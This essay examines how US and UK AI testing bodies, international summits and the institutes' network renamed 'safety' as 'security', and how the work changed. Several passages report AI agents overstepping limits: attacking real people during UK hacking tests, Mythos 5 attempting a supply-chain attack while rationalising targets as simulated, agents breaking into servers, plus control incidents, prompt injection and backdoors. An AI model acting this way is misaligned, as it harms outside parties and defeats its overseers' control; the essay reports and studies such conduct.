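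Congress has considered proposals to strengthen the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its present functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to offer. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST. It would also have the centre license private auditors of AI companies, though companies would not have to follow the auditors' advice. Some legislators have discussed moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's main mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with testing for danger.

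A law that only established the centre would make it harder to abolish, but a president could still replace its director or hold back a report. To prevent that, Congress would have to protect the director from dismissal and set a deadline for publishing results, with an exception for details that would help attackers. More money alone would improve the centre's work without stopping the White House from ignoring it.

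The latest change might make the centre harder to ignore. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Supporters of closer ties think they could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The Mythos decision lends their view some support, since the people who made it worked in or near the White House and the testers did not. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the industry.

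The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety. Government researchers crash-test cars and publish the data, so drivers can avoid a dangerous car even if no official acts on the results. If the centre can't publish what it learns about a dangerous AI model, its work protects people only when the officials who receive the results act, and some of those officials can also replace its director.

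## The UK institute after the change from safety to security

Britain's institute has had much steadier political support than its American counterpart, so it better shows how a new name can affect the work when nobody in government is trying to end it. It had also been renamed twice before. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, it was the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce before it became the AI Safety Institute, and its purpose stayed the same throughout.

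### A promise and an exclusion

In February 2025, ministers took one subject away from the institute and added another, while promising that its work would stay the same. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release on Peter Kyle's announcement in Munich, quotes his promise that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change." In the same release, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry), which would look for ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

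Ten days later Kyle gave two slightly different explanations for the exclusion. In his letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations" of such a body, which suggests that the government had not previously met those expectations. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected priorities the staff had always had. He added that their work didn't centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

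The institute's 2023 founding paper seems to conflict with the second account. In it, the UK government included both safety and security in the institute's scope, and listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things that early tests would probably cover. But the paper was a plan, and it doesn't prove that anyone at the institute spent much time on bias.

Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change may have been true of what the staff were doing that week, but it was not true of what the institute was supposed to do. Similarly, a hospital that had never had any young patients could announce that its work won't change and that it will no longer treat children. Its nurses would notice no difference, but parents who had read in its founding charter that it would treat children would have lost something.

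Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described a significant change of mission and predicted that the institute would devote itself to AI cyber threats. That was a fair reading of the Munich release, in which every example of a danger involved a person misusing AI. But in two later documents, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people. In one of them, a written statement, he added that the institute would be "critical" to dealing with these risks. Loss of control therefore stayed in the official remit, although the press release had not mentioned it.

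Kyle also said that work on bias would continue in his own department, which was funding technical and social remedies for discrimination through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and supporting AI assurance. In July 2026, a new prime minister broke up that department. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, makes the culture department responsible for misinformation and disinformation, and moves the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. It doesn't mention who is now responsible for bias in AI systems.

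### The agendas of 2023 and 2025

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, three months after the renaming. Comparing the agenda with the founding paper shows which topics survived.

| Topic | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes, under "dual-use capabilities" | Yes, as a separate area |
| Biological and chemical dangers | Yes | Yes, but with the details withheld |
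| Other crime | Partly, through weapons acquisition | Yes, as a separate area |
| Weak safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, as one of four priorities | Yes, with separate work on autonomous systems, control and alignment |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes, under "human influence" |
| Psychological effects | Yes | Yes, including emotional attachment to chatbots |
| Disinformation campaigns | Yes | Not by name; it mentions the mass spread of AI-generated content |
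| Democracy and trust in institutions | Yes | Only indirectly, as disruption to institutions |
| Jobs, markets and overreliance on AI | Not among the testing priorities | Yes, under "societal resilience" |
| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Biased outputs and discrimination | Yes | No |

Bias, discrimination and privacy no longer appear in the institute's agenda. Two smaller projects from 2023 are also missing: techniques for finding bias in training data, and methods for reducing "filter bubbles", in which a personalised assistant shows people only what they already agree with. The agenda is incomplete because the institute keeps some of its methods and aims secret, but the institute has little reason to hide work on discrimination.

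The agenda describes "societal resilience" as new for 2025, so the institute was starting to study other harms to society, including job losses and people's overreliance on AI, just after it put "security" in its name. The agenda also covers a market crash caused by several AI agents reacting to one another, which has no attacker, so ministers did not simply separate attacks from accidents.

Ministers seem to have removed bias as a topic because it would require officials to make contested judgements about fairness. Kyle's phrase about deciding what counts as bias resembles JD Vance's complaint in Paris, three days before the Munich announcement, that governments were using AI to push social agendas. This explains the removal of privacy less well, and Kyle's documents give no reason for it.

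If a hospital's AI program gives bad advice to all its patients, the agenda covers this as a health risk from unreliable outputs. That heading might also cover a program that gives worse advice to women than to men, but no team has the job of looking for the difference.

### Tests of hacking

The institute has kept testing whether AI models can break into computer networks, as one would expect of a security institute. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills. Its hardest test so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Staff spent five months designing, building and securing it, with outside help. Unlike their earlier simulations, it contained no deliberately planted way in.

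The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hardened cyber range, a cybersecurity test, was expected to defeat every model released in 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every attempt it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

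The institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, because better tools, a bigger budget or human help could improve their performance. But the result doesn't show that a real company would be as easy to break into. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The network also used no cloud services, which is unusual.

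The institute published all these caveats. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer networks, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still told British organisations to reassess their risks. The findings and this advice reached the public within a day.

### A failure without an attacker

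Work on loss of control is better evidence of continuity, because critics expected a security institute to drop this kind of work. The Center for AI Policy had compared focusing only on misuse to judging an aeroplane's safety by its pilot.

The renamed AI Security Institute continued to study how AI systems themselves could cause harm. Its agenda includes a set of 50 tasks that measure abilities an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. One team studies how developers could restrict and monitor a model that they don't fully trust. Another works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. In a post published the day after the agenda, the alignment team described its subject as systems that could cause "egregious harm" by acting on their own, outside human control. Its researchers thought that no known technical remedy would remain reliable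 for systems beyond human-level general intelligence.

The institute also pays outsiders to research misaligned AI through the £15 million Alignment Project, which it runs. The project's funders include Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. Shortly after the renaming, the institute opened a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* described this as money for research on security threats, but Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, mentioned human oversight of autonomous systems as one of the fund's aims.

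In July 2026 the institute had an accident of its own during a hacking test. It had given AI agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), staff paused their riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how they designed them. By 1 October they could resume most of their work.

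In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, had tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach the people who rely on it. The researchers recreated the test in a simulation and studied the model's actions and the reasoning it produced. It often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

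Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take such behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A model that gives invalid reasons for its actions is also harder to monitor.

This was a safety problem in the sense that researchers used in 2016. Nobody had told the model to attack outsiders, and its operators were government testers who wanted to prevent that kind of harm. The incident meets only half of the usual definition of loss of control, because the staff could stop the tests. The institute still investigated it as a fault in the model and published the results, even though the word "security" in its name suggests an enemy. Without its existing alignment team, the institute might have fixed its internet access and left the model's behaviour unexplained, even if any organisation would investigate an accident on its own premises.

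### A test of persuasion

Research on persuasion is an even less obvious job for a security institute, because a chatbot that changes voters' minds might never break a law or serve a hostile power. In June 2026 researchers from the institute and the University of Oxford, with colleagues at two other universities, published one of the largest studies of the subject, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study included four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

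In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

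The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but this didn't clearly improve their performance. The AI's replies had averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to human speed and length. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply rather than from greater rhetorical skill.

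In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children. All the exchanges were written, so the results may not hold on a doorstep, where a canvasser can smile and be hard to refuse.

The founding paper of 2023 had listed persuasion among the societal impacts of AI, and there is some continuity in staff too. The AI Safety Institute announced in its third progress report that it had hired Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts. He co-wrote the persuasion study.

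The study also suggests why this topic survived when bias did not. Hackenburg and colleagues could defend it on security grounds, because fraudsters could use a persuasive AI and a misaligned one might mislead the people checking it. They could also measure how far opinions moved without deciding which opinions were right. To study whether a chatbot treats men and women fairly, researchers first have to decide what counts as fair, which is the kind of decision Kyle said the institute was not there to make.

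### Access depends on the companies

Companies still choose whether to give the institute their models, as they did under the old name. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three months later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

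The interruption seems to have been short. On 12 October the government announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", and by December the institute had published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the gap overlapped with the institute's own pause after its accident, but that doesn't show the pause was the companies' reason, and the institute had no power to require the companies to cooperate in any case.

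The institute publishes more about American models than the American centre does. In May 2026 it reported on the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and on how well people can oversee AI systems. It has also found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had about the same hacking skills as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Work on chemical and biological dangers is mostly secret, so outsiders can't check whether it has changed.

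### Six times the American budget, or eight?

The Associated Press put the UK institute's budget at eight times that of the American centre, while Transformer put it at almost six times. The ratios differ mainly because only Transformer counted a loan to the American centre. Both imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million a year, or about £60 million to £67 million.

That is an unofficial total inferred from press reports. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for the institute, or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury did not say how many years the money had to last. If the institute spent it evenly over three years, its budget would rise to about $134 million to $144 million a year, which is nine to fourteen times the American centre's,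 depending on whether one counts the loan.

By Transformer's figures, the institute has nearly twice as much money per employee as the American centre, though some of it goes to outside researchers as grants. The British team also started small, with 23 technical researchers at the time of an early progress report and a plan to reach 50 or 60 by the end of that year.

techUK, a trade association for the technology industry, noted in *Budget Bytes* that it had asked for the increase in the institute's funding, which it called a "welcome win". Businesses that fear heavy regulation may find it easier to support an institute that cannot regulate them.

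### Closer to the prime minister

The institute has become more influential and closer to politicians. It has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

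Ministers are therefore likely to hear about a worrying result quickly, and they could also put pressure on the people who found it. They have commercial reasons to apply that pressure. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using its models in public services. In October 2026 the Treasury welcomed up to £200 million in free use of models from Anthropic and OpenAI for a new biosecurity laboratory. These arrangements lie outside the institute, but they mean the government benefits from its dealings with two companies whose models the institute tests. The AI Now Institute had worried about this kind of closeness to industry. So far the closeness hasn't stopped the UK institute from publishing unwelcome findings about both companies' models, or about its own mistakes.

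The government has started to act on the risks the institute studies, and has brought an old safety concern, loss of control, into security policy without changing its meaning much. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would explore using a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control, which they defined as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. They were also considering how organisations should report near misses. The autumn budget then set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

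The institute still can't stop a company from releasing an AI system, so Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, could only appeal to companies. He told them "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks.

### What Britain can and cannot tell other countries

The support has outlasted a change of governing party and, in July 2026, a change of prime minister. Privacy Laws & Business reported in *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* that Narayan kept the AI brief when his old department was abolished.

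In the UK institute's case, losing the word "safety" did not lead to the decline that some critics feared. Almost two years later, the institute had more money, was testing the newest models and had a large programme on failures that involve no attacker. The American centre also lost the word but had far more trouble, so losing the word can't alone explain the difference.

The British case alone can't establish that the change of name made no difference. Under its old name, the AI Safety Institute might have grown just as fast and kept a team on discrimination. Or the word "security" might have helped it win money from the Treasury. Its latest increase also came after a summer in which AI agents attacked real targets during tests, when almost any government would have been willing to pay for testing.

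It is equally hard to tell whether the change of name led the institute to drop bias and privacy. Ministers announced the new name and the exclusion of bias together, but they could have excluded bias just as easily without changing the name. To separate the effect of the name from that of the policy, a researcher would need to compare the institute with one whose government changed only the name, or with one that kept "safety" in its name and had similar funding and backing. Canada still has an AI Safety Institute, but comparing it with Britain's would be useful only if the comparison accounted for differences in size and in what ministers have asked each institute to do.

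The British record also does not show how well the work would survive unfriendly ministers or a shortage of money. If a future minister had to close a team, the alignment researchers could cite Kyle's statement to Parliament, which counted the models themselves among the risks. The same statement would give the minister a reason to turn down research on discrimination.

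## How the summits and the international network dropped the word

Britain and the United States helped found two international projects with "safety" in their names: a series of AI summits and a network of government testing institutes. Both have since dropped the word. The summits did so first, while both governments were still using it at home.

### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits". No later summit has had that title. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The next one, in June 2027, will be called simply the Geneva AI Summit. Katharina Frey, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser, told ThePrint that this name suited her country's "core values of neutrality".

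In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, leaders were already looking forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit". That was more than five months before Donald Trump won the election, so his return to office doesn't explain the titles. President Macron's reasons for the new emphasis were to present AI as an opportunity and attract investors, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, which also reports that France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

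The titles are a poor guide to what governments agreed. The strongest warnings came from Seoul, after "safety" had left the title.

| Summit | Severe risks in the final statement | Who signed | US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not | 28 countries and the EU | Both signed |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | 27 countries and the EU | Both signed |
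| Paris, 2025 | None | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Neither signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Both signed |

At Bletchley, governments worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In Seoul, ministers warned more specifically that an AI model might help a terrorist group make or deliver a chemical or biological weapon. They also warned that a model might escape human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

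The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes severe unless somebody reduces it, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. One threshold might be that a model can guide a biology student through a step that used to require a specialist. Testers can check for that, but not for "catastrophic harm" in general.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories used "safe" or "safety" six times and praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but did not mention weapons or loss of control. They promised to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity", and most of their other priorities concerned jobs, energy, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries. So they kept the societal harms and left out the other two families of risk, almost the reverse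 of what British ministers did to their institute that same week.

The New Delhi summit dropped the word from its text as well. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, doesn't contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", and uses "voluntary" ten times. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", governments agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley they had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks", according to the UK government. The same Delhi section appears in a revised draft of 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), so the wording wasn't a last-minute compromise.

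Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* argues that safety still played a part in Delhi, citing the declaration's sentence about "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". That reading is generous, because the sentence doesn't mention any threat AI should be secure against.

The number of signatories probably explains some of the change. Bletchley had about 100 participants from 30 countries, most of which had advanced AI. Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which CSIS says made agreement much harder. A government whose citizens have poor internet connections has little reason to focus on models that copy themselves in the negotiations. Rivalry between the signatories is a weaker explanation, because China signed the warning about catastrophe at Bletchley, although it did not sign in Seoul.

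### Who refused to sign in Paris

A government spokesperson explained Britain's refusal to sign by saying that the government agreed with much of the statement but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. On this account, there was too little in the statement about danger, which fits the new name that Peter Kyle announced for the British institute three days later. The prime minister's office denied that it was following the United States in refusing.

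There are reasons to doubt the government's explanation, however. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. A year later, Britain signed the Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention national security. Ministers may have changed their minds about what a summit statement was for, or the reason they gave in Paris may not have been the main one.

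The American government declined to say why it did not sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that it disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* treats the objection to diversity as widespread speculation, but the administration's later conduct supports that explanation. The United States signed the Delhi declaration, which, unlike the Paris statement, does not mention gender equality or linguistic diversity.

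The word "safety" doesn't seem to have kept either country from signing. JD Vance dismissed the word in his speech at the summit, but the statement contained little about AI safety for him to reject. Some people who cared about safety also opposed signing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called on countries to refuse because the text was so vague.

RUSI adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye attended Bletchley but are not on Canada's list of signatories. We can't tell from the list whether they objected to the text or just never got round to signing it.

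### The network changes its name

The network began in Seoul, where the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they wanted their institutes to work together on "the science of AI safety". The institutes launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In their mission statement (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024), they promised to help people understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways of minimising harm. The members were, and still are, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

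According to Rachovitsa, Britain and the United States had already proposed a new name once, and the network rejected it. She also reports that the United States did not take part in the second and third joint testing exercises, which Britain helped to lead. The director of South Korea's institute responded to the tension by saying, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear."

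The members then met in San Diego in the first week of December 2025 and confirmed the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. UK officials said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, dated 9 December, that the new focus reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December.

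This is a weak reason because, although faster progress in AI would justify more measurement, the members could already measure things under the old name. The leaders in Seoul had already listed joint evaluations, shared datasets and compatible methods among the network's likely tasks. The tone of the announcement is more revealing, since the British officials who wrote it said that public trust would help people adopt AI and create jobs, and they didn't mention risks or harm.

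The network more likely dropped the word because its other members wanted the Americans to take part again, though this is only a guess. There are small signs that the Americans did. NIST publicised the network's first list of practices in February 2026, and the network based its later guidance partly on a NIST document. If the guess is right, the members gave up the word to keep the Americans involved, as people like Brad Carson would have advised. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the network has produced since.

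### What the network has published

The February list appears in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It has eight points on which the members agree:

1. Decide what a test is for before running it.
2. Describe the methods so that somebody else can repeat them.
3. Match the conditions to the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its ordinary one.
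4. Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. Report each test separately.
6. Make the main findings understandable to people who aren't specialists.
7. Give the uncertainty, and make the test resemble real use.
8. Consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in them.

Most of this is ordinary good science, but testers need it. Suppose one institute gives a model a single attempt at each hacking task and no tools, and the model solves 20% of them. Another allows ten attempts and a search engine, and the same model solves 60%. A minister who sees only the two percentages might think one institute had made a mistake, or that they had tested different models. If the reports also gave the test conditions, she could see that the first figure is closer to what a careless beginner would get and the second to what a determined attacker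 would.

The list also has five open questions, and one matters a good deal for the meaning of "safety". The members couldn't agree on whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how what a tester measures could lead to harm in the real world. An AI model's score of 80% on a virology exam, for example, is a measurement. To turn it into a finding about safety, the tester has to explain who might use the knowledge, which step towards a weapon it would make easier, and what else that person would need.

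Participants in San Diego correctly noted that some evaluations don't measure risk. Someone comparing note-taking programs, for example, doesn't need to consider catastrophic risks. But the members founded the network to understand risks and reduce harm, so one would normally expect its tests to have some connection with harm. The new name may have mattered here, because a network for "measurement" can indefinitely leave open whether its tests need that connection. However, members could have disagreed about this earlier, under the old name, and the American centre still tests for particular dangers.

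The members met again in Seoul in mid-2026 and completed their first full guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for evaluators outside government and covers how to choose tests, how to make results comparable, how to get a model to perform as well as it can, and what records to keep. The members plan to address AI agents next.

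Three institutes also published papers on the open questions. Singapore's is about testing a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. A bank's chatbot, for example, consists of a model, the bank's documents and a filter that blocks some answers, and a fault in any of them could mislead a customer. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for material that could help somebody make weapons or attack computers. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to first ask which decision a test would inform and what result would change it. None of the three papers is about risk models.

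The network seems to have dropped one of its original tasks. In Seoul, the leaders suggested that the institutes might monitor "AI harms and safety incidents" together. Neither of the network's two accounts of its work in 2026 mentions incidents, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that year. The American centre has published guidance on handling incidents, but it did so alone.

### The bodies that kept "safety"

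Singapore and Canada still had an AI Safety Institute in mid-2026. Rachovitsa's 2025 list also includes institutes in Japan and South Korea. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security is harder to classify because *sécurité*, the word used in its French name, can mean either safety or security.

There is little sign that the institutes that kept "safety" in their names cover more risks than the others. Canada's institute would make exceptions for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, which are much the same as those on the American centre's list. Someone who read the Singaporean, Canadian and French papers with the names removed couldn't tell which institutes had "safety" in their titles. But these papers are about method and were written for a network with "measurement" in its name, so they are weak evidence of what the institutes do at home.

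The clearest case of a broader scope is the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version existed by the Seoul summit, and the first full edition came out a week before the Paris summit. As Rachovitsa describes it, the report covers bias, privacy, loss of control, unreliable systems, market concentration, copyright and the danger that many services will depend on a single point of failure. The British institute's research agenda doesn't cover bias or privacy. Yet Britain, the United States and China all had representatives on the 30-country panel that advised on the report.

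The report's breadth may have more to do with the kind of work it is than with its name. It summarises existing research, so it can add a chapter on copyright if a few experts have time to write one. An institute that wants to add a subject to its tests has to hire staff, pay for computing and persuade a company to give it access to a model.

Differences in funding also make the institutes hard to compare. Rachovitsa calls the British one the only well-resourced institute of its kind. Suppose a small institute has 20 researchers and a list of eight risks, while a large one has 200 researchers and a list of five. The small institute officially covers more risks, but it has two or three people for each, while the large one has 40. If loss of control is on both lists, the large institute will probably learn far more about it, despite its narrower remit.

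The EU's AI Office, which has a safety unit, enforces the AI Act, under which the European Commission can demand information from companies that build general-purpose models and can fine them. The British and American institutes, by contrast, depend on companies' consent. If the European unit turned out to examine more kinds of harm than the institutes do, the law would be a much better explanation than the word "safety", since officials who enforce a statute have to deal with whatever risks legislators put in it.

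China also has a counterpart, though it isn't a member of the network. CSIS reported around the time of the Paris summit that China had announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, and that it worked somewhat differently from the American and British ones. Chinese has a single word for safety and security, so asking which of the two a Chinese institute has kept makes little sense.

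## Which ideas kept their meaning under the new names

A definition is a better guide to an idea than an institute's name, because whoever writes it has to decide what counts. In October 2026 the American centre helped write a definition that doesn't use the word "safety" but covers much of what safety researchers call loss of control.

### Loss of control becomes a "control incident"

The definition appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). CISA is the federal agency that helps defend civilian computer networks. The document's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

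The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence") as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or to let people oversee it. The actions can occur during development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

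*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, mentions a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not place orders. Suppose a company asks such an agent to compare prices for office chairs, and it buys 400 of them. This is a control incident because nobody told the agent to buy anything. It would be one even without a written rule against buying, because the task implied the limit. If the agent instead misreads a price and recommends the wrong chair, it has made a mistake but stayed within its task.

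A "near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent fills in an order for 400 chairs and the payment system rejects it, that is probably a near-miss. A strict reader could argue that the attempt had already compromised the company's policy. The agencies have left severity scoring for later, so for now companies will have to decide such cases themselves.

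American law already defines a cybersecurity incident, roughly as an event that endangers a computer system or its information, or that violates security policies. The agencies explain that a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident, though one event can be both.

| What happens | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
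|---|---|---|
| A thief guesses a password and copies customer records | No | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company's server to finish its task, though nobody told it to | Yes | Yes |
| An agent moves a factory robot that it had no permission to use | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An attacker's hidden message makes an agent send out customer records | No | Yes |
| An agent recommends the wrong chair | No | No |

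The two categories are harder to separate than they appear in the table. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes violations of acceptable-use policies, so a lawyer could argue that the robot case belongs in both. The definition also includes imminent threats, which the new guidance classifies separately as near-misses.

Journalists soon put the official term into plainer words that kept its meaning. Townsend (2026), for example, used "rogue AI agents" in the title *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

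### When an attacker gives the instructions

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes, for example, misbehavior caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, or by a backdoor that somebody deliberately built into the model. The agencies treat such an action as instructed, and it can't be the primary cause of a control incident.

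Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by whether there is an adversary. The NSA and CISA are security agencies, yet they have helped to define a kind of failure that has no attacker. The Center for AI Policy had feared that security bodies would neglect such failures.

The exclusion has a practical reason. Suppose two agents each email a customer list to a stranger, one because a hidden line in a message told it to, and the other because it worked out that the stranger could help it finish its task. The customers suffer the same loss, but the first company needs to stop attackers from reaching its agent, while the second needs to find out why its agent ignored its limits.

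In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. He has a point, because an agent that obeys a stranger's web page is also outside its operator's control, and "instructed" is an odd word for something the operator never wanted. But the exclusion applies only to this category of incident, and the American centre does test for prompt injection, as it did with GLM-5.2.

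He also objects that the agencies wrote for the companies that build and test agents, not for the people those agents harm. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. By his tally, the number is probably over 80. He writes that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent at the time.

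Victims may also have trouble using the definition, because they can't see who or what gave the instructions. According to TechRadar, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Until then, the victim knows only that something got in. The definition is more useful to investigators who already have the agent's records.

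A lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that companies must hand over in lawsuits. For instance, if an insurer covered cyberattacks but excluded control incidents, a company that lost $10 million to a misbehaving agent would have a strong reason to look for a hidden instruction.

### What the new definition adds and leaves out

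Loss of control is usually defined as a situation in which AI systems act outside their operators' intentions and people can't readily correct or stop them. The agencies kept the first part of this definition and dropped the second.

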